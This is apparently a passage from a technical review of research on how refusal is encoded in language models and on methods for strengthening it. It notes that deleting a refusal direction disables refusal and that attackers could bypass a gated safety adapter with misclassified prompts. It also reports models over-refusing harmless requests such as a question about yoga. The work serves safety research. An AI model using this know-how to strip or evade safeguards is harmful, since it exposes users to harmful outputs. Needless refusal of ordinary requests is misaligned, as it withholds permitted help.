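*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction from the models' activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

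Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, built a rank-1 weight update from such a direction. They estimated the direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then changed every matrix W that writes to the hidden state to

W + αsw̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. The method, called ROSI, needs no training. The table shows results before and after the change for four of the nine aligned models they tested.

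| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 | 78.8 → 78.9 |

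This is good evidence that one output direction can strengthen refusal in a model that already refuses. It was less effective against jailbreaks, which still succeeded more than a third of the time on all three Qwen models. (Mou and colleagues measured a much lower starting rate for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, but they used a different classifier.)

The input direction w̄ has no obvious connection with harm. Its product with x is the average entry of the layer's original output, so ROSI applies its push without testing whether a request is harmful. The selectivity must therefore come from how the model responds to the push. Perhaps clearly harmless requests are so far from triggering a refusal that a small push changes nothing, while harmful requests that the model nearly refused before are now refused. Harmless requests that sound harmful could then be refused too. The 512 ordinary instructions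 in the compliance test probably include few of these, and the smallest model still lost seven points on that test.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the safety direction is "largely orthogonal" to the representations needed for knowledge and reasoning. They infer this from scores on six benchmarks, without measuring an angle. A change too small to disturb those abilities would give the same scores even if it weren't orthogonal. The scores also weren't all stable, since four of the nine models lost between two and five points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

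### Several directions and cones

Later studies found more than one direction that affects refusal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse jailbreaks, using a dataset in which half the examples were harmless. They then fitted a linear map Mx + b that predicts each layer's activation after training from its activation x before training. The singular vectors of M − I, where I is the identity matrix, give the directions in which training moved the activations.

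The shift in activations was approximately low-rank. After supervised training, one direction captured most of it in the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed peaked around layer 20. The measurement covers only the first generated token, where the model begins either an apology or an answer, so a full response might involve more directions.

The strongest direction predicted refusal well in later layers. Several weaker ones responded to features of the jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a mention of ChatGPT, and strengthened or weakened the main direction. Removing one of these weaker directions from the trained model stopped it from refusing one type of jailbreak but didn't affect its refusals of other types. The model had therefore learned to refuse partly in response to the style of its training prompts. After training on 80 examples of each type of jailbreak, four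 types each succeeded at most 12% of the time, but prompts reworded to avoid the telltale phrases succeeded 42% of the time.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing average activations. They found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all combinations

λ1b1 + λ2b2 + … + λNbN, with every λ ≥ 0

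where the b's are perpendicular directions. They found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although more of the sampled directions failed to control refusal as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their hidden states have more room for separate directions.

Their search also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests, which reduced side effects. Deleting the usual refusal direction, calculated from average activations, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Deleting the direction they had trained lowered it only to 67.9. The usual direction evidently carries information that the model also uses to answer questions truthfully, and the trained direction reduced this overlap without eliminating it.

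Wollschläger and colleagues then tested whether perpendicular directions are independent. If directions r and v are perpendicular, deleting v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that point in the network. But in Gemma 2 2B, deleting either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

Even a linear layer can let a change in one direction affect a perpendicular one. Suppose a layer adds the second coordinate of an activation to the first, which turns (1, 2) into (3, 2). Setting the second coordinate to zero beforehand gives (1, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged. The first coordinate of the output therefore falls from 3 to 1, although the two coordinates are perpendicular. A safety update could affect a model's mathematics in the same way, even if the update writes in a direction perpendicular to every direction the model uses for mathematics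 in that layer.

The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if deleting either one from the activations doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction in any layer. When the researchers added this condition to their search, they found several refusal directions that approximately satisfied it, each generally less effective than the one before. This shows that refusal directions can be approximately independent of each other, though the researchers had to optimise for it. All of these directions control refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal is independent of other abilities.

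*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and pointing out that a request is incomplete. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. On a test set where Gemma-2-9B originally refused half the harmful and half the harmless prompts, every direction raised both rates above 90%. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while others made it raise legal or moral objections.

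This result suggests that a better output direction won't prevent over-refusal, and that the adapter's input directions have to do that. A low-rank adapter might still avoid refusing harmless requests, because it can vary the amount it adds through vᵀx, while the experiment added the same vector for every prompt.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may answer a request even when its activations represent the request as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed this in 2025. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal without removing the harmfulness signal.

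In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced two directions of a similar kind through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The directions were strongly opposed in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, but in deep layers the cosine approached the level expected of two random vectors. They interpret this as a separation between recognising harm and acting on it.

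Their behavioural tests show that the separation differs between models. They added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts. Qwen went from interpreting 8% of the prompts as harmful to 96%, and Mistral from 27% to 74%. Both models refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted as harmful. Llama interpreted 42% as harmful but refused fewer than a tenth of those, and usually wrote something dark with a warning. In Qwen and Mistral, recognition still led to refusal even though the recognition and refusal directions were almost perpendicular in the deep layers.

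Adding the refusal direction to harmless instructions also affected the models very differently. Llama refused 96% of a sample from Alpaca, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. One direction may therefore summarise refusal well in some models and poorly in others.

A little training can be enough, possibly because a chat model's activations already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. The adapter may only need to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. If so, it would work less well on requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful, and it would tend to refuse harmless requests that the model mistakes for harmful ones. Experiments that only add or delete a refusal direction can't check these predictions, because they don't test which activations the adapter responds to.

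### Side effects between kinds of refusal

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one behaviour affects others in six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment used 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and against a platform's policy. They kept a fifth of each category for testing.

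They presented every request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies. They then calculated a two-dimensional subspace for each category from the differences between the two sets of activations. They measured the overlap between two categories on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to gradients.

To find side effects, they deleted one category's subspace and measured the change in

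log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

for requests in every category. The table gives their averages over the last 12 layers of three models. The overlaps exclude the directions most closely linked to the choice between refusing and complying.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
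| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The effects on other categories were more than 90% as large as the effect on the category itself. A change of 3.71 alters the odds of choosing REFUSE over COMPLY by a factor of about 41. Two random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0005, so the categories share far more structure than expected by chance.

Part of the result follows from the method. The subspaces that Sharma and colleagues deleted still contained the shared signal for refusing or complying, so deleting one should affect every category. The experiment is therefore better evidence that different refusals share a common control than that their topic-specific parts interfere.

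Overlap also predicted the size of the side effects poorly. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Side effects also depended on how closely the deleted subspace aligned with the refuse-or-comply decision. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexually explicit ones, but deleting the subspaces for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. An overlap score can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

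Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with jailbreak prompts and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But their main results compare one kind of refusal with another, so they don't show how much a safety adapter would impair the model's mathematics or programming.

### An adapter built from activation features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, most of them zero. Its decoder has a direction for each feature and adds up these directions, weighted by the numbers. Individual features are often easier to interpret than neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things.

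Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used such features to choose an adapter's starting directions. Wang and colleagues presented the method, called SAILS, at the ACL conference in July 2026. It has three steps:

1. Run safe and unsafe answers through the model and find the features whose average activity differs most.
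2. Take those features' decoder directions and reduce them to a few perpendicular ones.
3. Use these directions as the starting columns of B, then train the adapter as usual.

The columns of B are the adapter's output directions, so SAILS uses features to set the directions in which the adapter can change activations, but not to set which inputs trigger those changes.

Wang and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 11,532 safety examples and 2,883 general ones from Alpaca, so the results don't reflect safety training alone. The adapters changed the attention output matrices of four or five layers. Another language model scored answers to harmful prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. The capability score combines results from tests of science questions, common sense and reading.

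| Model | Safe (%), full | Safe (%), LoRA | Safe (%), SAILS | Capability, original | Capability, full | Capability, LoRA | Capability, SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.2 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 0.411 | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 0.674 | 0.339 | 0.652 | 0.670 |

SAILS reached safety rates of up to 99.6% while training about 0.2% of the parameters. It was safer than ordinary LoRA on all three models and kept more capability, although its capability advantage on Gemma-2-2B was negligible.

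Wang and colleagues note that the original models' capability scores aren't directly comparable with the others. If the score is an average accuracy, random guessing would score roughly 0.35, so most of the Gemma scores are close to chance. The original 9B model even scored below the 2B one. The Llama results are more informative and show little loss of capability with either type of adapter.

The safety rate may also overstate the quality of the answers. In one of the paper's examples of a successful refusal, the model answers a question about smuggling drugs by asking who the user's favourite superhero is. A judge looking for harmful content would accept this reply, but it suggests that training damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. The experiments did not test for over-refusal.

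SAILS also gives limited support to the idea of a fixed safety subspace. During training, the adapters' output directions moved an average of 41 to 54 degrees from their starting positions. On Gemma-2-2B, an extra penalty reduced this movement to about 10 degrees, but the safety rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. The best adapters therefore wrote largely outside the subspace identified by the features. Starting from random directions of the same size would test whether the features matter. Ordinary LoRA can't test this because it starts with B at zero, so it differs from SAILS in more than its choice of directions.

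A rank-1 adapter did poorly in this experiment, with a safety rate of 86.2% on Gemma-2-2B, although rank 1 was enough for refusal training on reasoning models. The Gemma model had no instruction tuning, so its adapter probably had to learn how to answer a user as well as when to refuse.

### Why few dimensions do not mean independence

Other behaviours may depend on the directions that control refusal, however few there are. Suppose another behaviour depends on the hidden state h through wᵀh. Adding cu to h changes wᵀh by cwᵀu. Refusal can be one-dimensional whether wᵀu is zero or large. The losses on TruthfulQA suggest that wᵀu isn't zero for every other behaviour, and Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments show that a zero in one layer doesn't prevent interference in later layers.

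Low dimensionality makes it plausible that a small adapter can switch refusal on. Whether the adapter affects other abilities depends heavily on its input directions. If vᵀx is close to zero for ordinary requests, the adapter adds almost nothing to the hidden state, and those abilities are preserved even if they use u. This is the rank-1 case of the activation condition. It doesn't require harmful and harmless prompts to occupy separate subspaces, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that they don't.

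A rank-1 adapter would make this easy to check, since the update to each matrix has only one input direction, v. Researchers could record vᵀx on mathematics problems, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. High values on the harmless requests would be a warning of over-refusal, even if the values on mathematics were near zero and the benchmark scores hadn't changed.

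## Training methods that enforce separation

If ordinary LoRA training already kept refusal separate from a model's other abilities, enforcing the separation should help little. Researchers have tried to enforce it by removing part of each safety gradient, by confining the update to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and by switching the adapter off for harmless prompts. Their results test the claim about LoRA only where they also trained a plain LoRA adapter well enough to be a fair comparison.

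### Removing a capability subspace from the gradient

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues enforce the gradient condition while training all of a model's weights. Their method, OGPSA, has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on ordinary examples of each ability to protect. Sun and colleagues used 200 general instructions and 200 factual questions, which gave two reference gradients.
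2. Turn the reference gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U.
3. At each training step, subtract from the safety gradient g its component along those directions, and update the weights θ with what remains.
4. Recalculate U regularly, because the reference gradients change as the weights change. The interval was 30 steps for refusal training and five for DPO.

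With η as the learning rate, the third step is

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg), θ ← θ − ηg̃

Suppose a model has two weights, with a reference gradient of (3, 4) and a safety gradient of (1, −2). At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary safety step changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.2). To first order, this lowers the safety loss by 0.5 and raises the reference loss by 0.5. The unit vector along the reference gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient's component along it is −1. Subtracting that component from the safety gradient gives (1.6, −1.2), so the new step is (−0.16, 0.12). To first order, this step leaves the reference loss unchanged and still lowers the safety loss by 0.4.

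The projection also removes components that would have helped. If the safety gradient were (−1, 2), an ordinary step would lower both losses, but OGPSA would still subtract the shared part. SPF, a method from Zhang and colleagues that protects refusals during later training, projects only when the two gradients conflict.

Sun and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows their results. The StrongREJECT score is an average over two kinds of jailbreak, and higher scores mean a safer model. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that small models mostly get wrong.

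| Model | Training | StrongREJECT (%) | SimpleQA (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (original) | 56.59 | 1.90 | 67.28 | 71.07 |
| | Full, safety only | 97.27 | 0.72 | 57.12 | 70.00 |
| | Full, mixed data | 71.38 | 3.54 | 58.60 | 67.43 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 96.62 | 0.42 | 51.20 | 69.07 |
| | OGPSA | 94.81 | 2.88 | 60.26 | 70.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original) | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 |
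| | Full, safety only | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 72.00 |
| | Full, mixed data | 70.38 | 3.47 | 53.42 | 69.93 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 95.54 | 0.67 | 51.39 | 71.50 |
| | OGPSA | 87.37 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 73.21 |

OGPSA scored two or three points lower on safety than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's ability. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the drop in IFEval score from seven points to about one. The plain adapter lost 13 to 16 points on the same test, more than full fine-tuning did. By contrast, the adapters of Mou and colleagues were nearly lossless.

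However, Sun and colleagues trained the adapter for three epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times the rate Mou and colleagues used. When they followed refusal training with DPO, the Llama adapter's score on GPQA fell to 10.27%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the adapter was probably refusing questions or ignoring the answer format. It looks overtrained, and might have done much better with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

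The summary measure also makes OGPSA look better than most of the individual scores do. It averages the relative change on ten tests. When DPO followed refusal training on Qwen2.5-7B, OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. The original model scores only 3.33% on SimpleQA, so recovering 2.5 points there counts as a 75% improvement, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which the average rose. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SimpleQA change is larger than the whole improvement.

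It's surprising that the method works, since it protects only two directions among more than 7 billion, and a random gradient would have almost no component along them. The refusal gradient must share something substantial with the reference gradients, probably the choice between answering and refusing. In one test, Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen's SimpleQA score still recovered from 0.79% to 3.44%, although such problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. General instructions alone raised the score only to 1.16%, so the kind of question matters. The projection may therefore protect a general willingness to answer short questions more than knowledge. An over-refusal test would help to check this, but Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest.

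The fourth step was essential. With U calculated once and never updated, Qwen scored 1.02% on SimpleQA and 58.04% on IFEval, hardly better than without any projection. The directions that matter for these abilities evidently move during training, so it is less plausible that an adapter could avoid them simply by starting out perpendicular to them.

Some of the results need another explanation, because to first order a projection can only slow down safety learning, as it did in the two-weight example. When Sun and colleagues added the projection to DPO, Qwen became safer, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 63.60% to 72.64%.

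### Leaving ordinary activations unchanged

Niu and colleagues enforce the activation condition during reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to each harmful request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 scores them. Each update leaves out the part of the gradient that would change the layers' outputs on a protected sample of 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code.

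On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 13.83% to 0.50% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.50% to 0.18% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and code stayed within about a point of the originals. Llama lost three points on an instruction-following test, the largest loss.

When Niu and colleagues ran the same training without the projection, the models became safe but lost considerable ability. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities, the models kept their abilities but were much less safe. The data and rewards were the same, so this comparison is good evidence that the projection itself helped. None of the baselines was an adapter, so the comparison does not cover LoRA.

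Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence on whether safety can use separate directions. As they increased the sample of ordinary text from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more ability but became less safe. If refusal could rely entirely on directions that ordinary text doesn't use, protecting more ordinary text would not reduce safety. Refusal and ordinary text therefore seem to need at least some of the same directions.

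A later rerun suggests that the constraint can also prevent most of the learning. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used the method as a baseline on four models and averaged attack success over seven benchmarks. Average attack success fell from 2.87% to 1.18% on Qwen3-4B, but rose from 4.59% to 4.68% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.26% to 5.35% on Llama-3.2-3B, and stayed at 3.75% on Llama-3-8B. Training hardly changed the Llama models, since many of their individual scores were identical before and after. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have found its best settings, but good ability scores are weak evidence that the method works when safety hardly improves.

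Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply the same condition without changing the model's weights. They add a correction to the hidden state h at some of the middle layers:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix. The method runs about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model and, on Llama-3.1-8B, treats the 1,638 directions with the most energy as occupied. Δ may respond only to the other 2,458 directions, or 60% of the total. The method then fits Δ by regression under this constraint, so that Δh is close to a fixed refusal direction r whenever h comes from one of 2,000 harmful prompts.

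The target is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, so the solution has rank 1 and can be written as Δ = rvᵀ. AlphaSteer therefore shows what a rank-1 update can do when its input direction v is chosen to be present in harmful prompts but absent from harmless ones.

It raised the share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 48% to 92%, while compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest fell only from 92.4% to 91.2%. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused 97% and 98% of jailbreaks, and their compliance with the harmless prompts fell by two or three percentage points. Adding r to every prompt instead stopped all the jailbreaks on Llama, but reduced compliance with harmless prompts to 4%.

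Sheng and colleagues also compared AlphaSteer with refusal training on the same amount of data. The Llama model trained to refuse rejected only 69% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on 100 competition mathematics problems fell from 45% to 27%. With AlphaSteer, its accuracy was 46%.

The result depends heavily on the amount of harmless data. Cutting the harmless prompts from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered compliance on XSTest from 91.2% to 58%. Leaving out all the mathematics prompts barely lowered mathematics scores on Llama and Gemma, but lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by four points. The remaining prompts covered 92% of the energy in the mathematics activations. Mathematics, at least, doesn't seem to have its own subspace that a developer must sample separately.

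### Switching the adapter off for harmless prompts

A gate avoids the question of directions altogether. *CLEAR*, a paper from August 2026, multiplies a safety adapter by a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x:

h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

This method separates prompts rather than subspaces, because the layer gives exactly its original output when g(x) is 0, even if ΔW lies entirely along the leading directions of W.

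CLEAR calculates the score by first running the prompt through the original model with the adapter off. A small network, the gate, takes the hidden states at three layers and outputs a single score, which scales the adapter for the whole answer. The gate and the adapter train together on 261,559 prompts from WildJailbreak, about half of them harmful. The gate learns to predict which prompts are harmful, with extra weight on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. Another loss term penalises any pair in which the harmful prompt's score doesn't exceed the harmless prompt's by a set margin. The adapter learns only from the harmful prompts and their safe answers.

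The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an adapter of the same rank that is always on. Each figure is the median of three runs. False refusals are the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Method | HarmBench attack success (%) | Harmful XSTest prompts refused (%) | False refusals (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 32.25 | 88.50 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
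| | Full | 2.00 | 94.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| | LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 82.50 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| | CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 9.50 | 48.50 | 4.80 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| | Full | 0.00 | 90.00 | 5.20 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| | LoRA, always on | 1.00 | 88.50 | 4.40 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| | CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.00 | 9.60 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

CLEAR's advantage in the table is clearest on Llama-3-8B, where it lowered attack success from 32.3% to 0.5% and kept a GSM8K score of 73.46%, about seven points above both alternatives. On Gemma-2-2B, it recovered only 3.4 of the 8.3 points that the always-on adapter had lost.

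The over-refusal results are mixed. Of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, CLEAR's gated model refused 12 on Llama, compared with 16 for the always-on adapter. On Gemma, CLEAR refused 24 and the always-on adapter 11. The gated model also refused more harmful prompts, so part of the difference on Gemma may reflect a stronger general tendency to refuse.

The gate opens on some ordinary text. If it stayed near zero, CLEAR would score almost the same as the original model on every ability test, but on Llama it lost three points on MMLU, slightly more than the always-on adapter. MMLU includes questions on medicine, law and computer security, which the gate may partly misclassify as harmful requests.

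#### How strong the always-on baseline is

The comparison is less favourable to CLEAR than it looks, because the always-on adapter differs from the safety-only adapter that Mou and colleagues tested. The paper lists the same training data for all three methods, including 128,781 harmless examples. The always-on adapter therefore appears to have learned the answers to harmless prompts as well, while CLEAR's adapter learned only from harmful ones. Training on so many general answers could change how a model solves maths problems, which is one possible reason for the eight-point loss on GSM8K.

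The researchers report only one setting for the baseline, the same one they used for CLEAR's adapter. The learning rate was 3e-4, 30 times the rate in Mou and colleagues' experiments, and the dataset was about 65 times as large. An adapter that is off for most harmless prompts can tolerate strong training better than one that is always on, so using the same setting for both can favour CLEAR. The simplest control would be to take CLEAR's finished adapter, fix the gate at 1 and repeat the tests. That would show how much of the seven points comes from the gate and how much from the data.

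Results on four Qwen2.5 models make the gate's contribution harder to judge. CLEAR cut HarmBench attack success to 2% or less on all of them and changed GSM8K by at most 1.2 points. But on the three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the average gate score was less than 0.1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. If the harmless scores were well above zero, much of the adapter was active on harmless prompts and did little damage, which would favour plain LoRA. If all the scores were close to zero, the gate may have worked as intended. The paper reports only the differences for these models, and it includes no always-on adapter for any of them. One of the four is Qwen2.5-7B, on which Mou and colleagues' adapter did little damage without a gate.

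#### When the gate is wrong

A bad gate can reduce accuracy more than having no gate. In one of the paper's own tests, Gemma scored 34.42% on GSM8K with a gate that read a single layer, almost four points lower than with the always-on adapter. Sheng and colleagues found a more extreme failure in CAST, an earlier method that adds a refusal direction when a similarity score crosses a threshold. All three of their models scored zero on both mathematics tests with CAST. On Llama-3.1-8B, they traced this to the threshold, which classified most mathematics questions as harmful.

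The opposite error, giving a harmful prompt a gate score near zero, is more dangerous because the prompt then reaches the original model. The original Llama-3-8B answered about a third of HarmBench requests. An attacker who finds prompts that the gate misclassifies can bypass the adapter completely, which isn't possible with an always-on adapter because it has no gate.

Gates can still compete with a null-space constraint. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scores each token and uses the score to scale the correction to the activations. On three models, it gave a better trade-off between safety and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer, although the comparison used the paper's own implementation of AlphaSteer.

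### Whether the gains count against plain LoRA

Unlike a safety-only adapter, all of these methods need harmless data. OGPSA used 400 reference examples, Niu and colleagues used 1,000, AlphaSteer used about 14,000 and CLEAR used almost 129,000. A fair comparison therefore requires an adapter trained on the same harmless examples. The closest baseline is the always-on adapter in the CLEAR experiments. Choosing the examples well, as Xue and colleagues did with matched harmless requests, might matter more than projecting or gating.

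The always-on adapters in these experiments lost about eight points on GSM8K in one study and at least 13 points on IFEval in another. Like the results for adapters trained on SafeChain, these losses show that low rank alone doesn't protect other abilities. However, the adapters in both studies were trained much harder than those of Mou and colleagues, so the losses don't show that a lightly trained adapter fails to separate safety from other abilities.

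In AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues found that each of the three models they tested has a rank-1 update with an input direction that mostly ignores harmless prompts. They needed thousands of harmless prompts to find it, and compliance dropped sharply when they used only 3,000. Nothing in the loss for safety-only training favours such a direction. An adapter has updates in many layers and may not need each one to be so selective. Even so, the drop makes it unlikely that refusal training on harmful requests alone would find an equally good direction.

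SafeSteer, by Li and colleagues, got good results without enforcing any separation in the weights. It adds a refusal direction to a copy of the model, so that the copy refuses everything, and identifies the 50 tokens that this makes most likely. It then trains the original model on 100 harmful requests to match the copy's probabilities for those tokens only, without restricting the direction of the weight update. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the average ability score went from 68.90% to 69.17%.

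A direct test would apply OGPSA's projection to an adapter trained with Mou and colleagues' data and settings, and record how much of each safety gradient the projection removes. If LoRA already separates safety from other abilities, the projection should remove very little and the benchmark scores should hardly change. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with LoRA but did not combine the two, and they leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work.

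## Durability, stacking and removal of safety adapters

Mou and colleagues call LoRA safety adapters "plug-and-play" patches. Such a patch should work alongside other patches, survive later training, combine with adapters for other tasks and be cleanly removable. They tested only whether the patches work alongside each other, in an experiment with three rounds of refusal training.

### Three rounds of refusal training

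Developers often alternate between searching for new attacks and training the model to resist them. To imitate this, Mou and colleagues divided SafeEdit's 15 jailbreak types into three groups and introduced one group per round. The table compares the results with those of a single training run on all the data. Attack success is again measured on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Stage | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
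|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Round 1 | 10.80 | 7.39 | 54.06 | 45.8 |
| | Round 2 | 5.75 | 7.22 | 53.54 | 46.4 |
| | Round 3 | 1.50 | 7.16 | 53.70 | 45.8 |
| | Single run | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Round 1 | 32.55 | 7.90 | 70.18 | 71.2 |
| | Round 2 | 21.70 | 7.65 | 70.00 | 70.4 |
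| | Round 3 | 14.55 | 7.63 | 69.83 | 70.2 |
| | Single run | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |

Both models became safer in every round and lost little ability. But three rounds gave less protection than one run on the same data, and attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded almost twice as often. Later rounds may have weakened what the model learned in earlier ones. Separate results for each group of jailbreaks would show whether this happened.

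The baseline was full fine-tuning with DPO, so it differed from the adapter in both the weights it changed and the loss it minimised. On Llama-3.1-8B, full DPO lowered the MMLU score to 44.65% by the third round but raised the MATH-500 score to 47.6%, which again suggests a change in answer format. On Qwen2.5-7B, it preserved ability about as well as the adapter but left attack success at 21.35%. The experiment therefore shows that refusal training with LoRA can proceed in stages with little loss of ability, but not that staged refusal training of all the weights would do more damage.

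Mou and colleagues write that each round can train "an additional patch", but they don't specify whether they added a new adapter to the earlier ones or continued training the same one. They probably didn't train a fresh adapter on all the data collected so far. If they had, the third round would have repeated the single run, and the gap of almost seven points between the two on Qwen2.5-7B is too large to be noise on a test of about 2,000 prompts.

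A developer could remove the second of three separate adapters if it caused false refusals, but undoing the second round of a single adapter trained three times would mean returning to an earlier saved copy and losing everything learned since. A good test of whether separate adapters are modular would be to remove one and check that only the jailbreaks it was meant to stop start working again.

The attacks also came from a fixed collection. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would adapt their prompts to each new version of the model.

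### What later fine-tuning does to refusals

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using DPO on 65,600 preference examples, after which none of their test attacks succeeded. After further training on grade-school mathematics, 11% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 32% after training on Alpaca and 52% after training on Dolly, both general instruction datasets.

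The loss of safety can build up when a developer adapts a model several times. *SafeAnchor* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA on medical, legal and programming data in turn, using 5,000 examples of each. A combined safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. After two more domains, finance and science, it was 24.9.

Fewer refusals can't account for all of that decline. The score is the average of three measures: refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from social bias on BBQ. Losing every refusal would lower the score by at most 33.3 points, but it fell by 47.8 over the first three domains, so at least 14.5 points must have come from the other two measures. Refusals did decline too, and after the three domains the model refused only 31.2% of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes.

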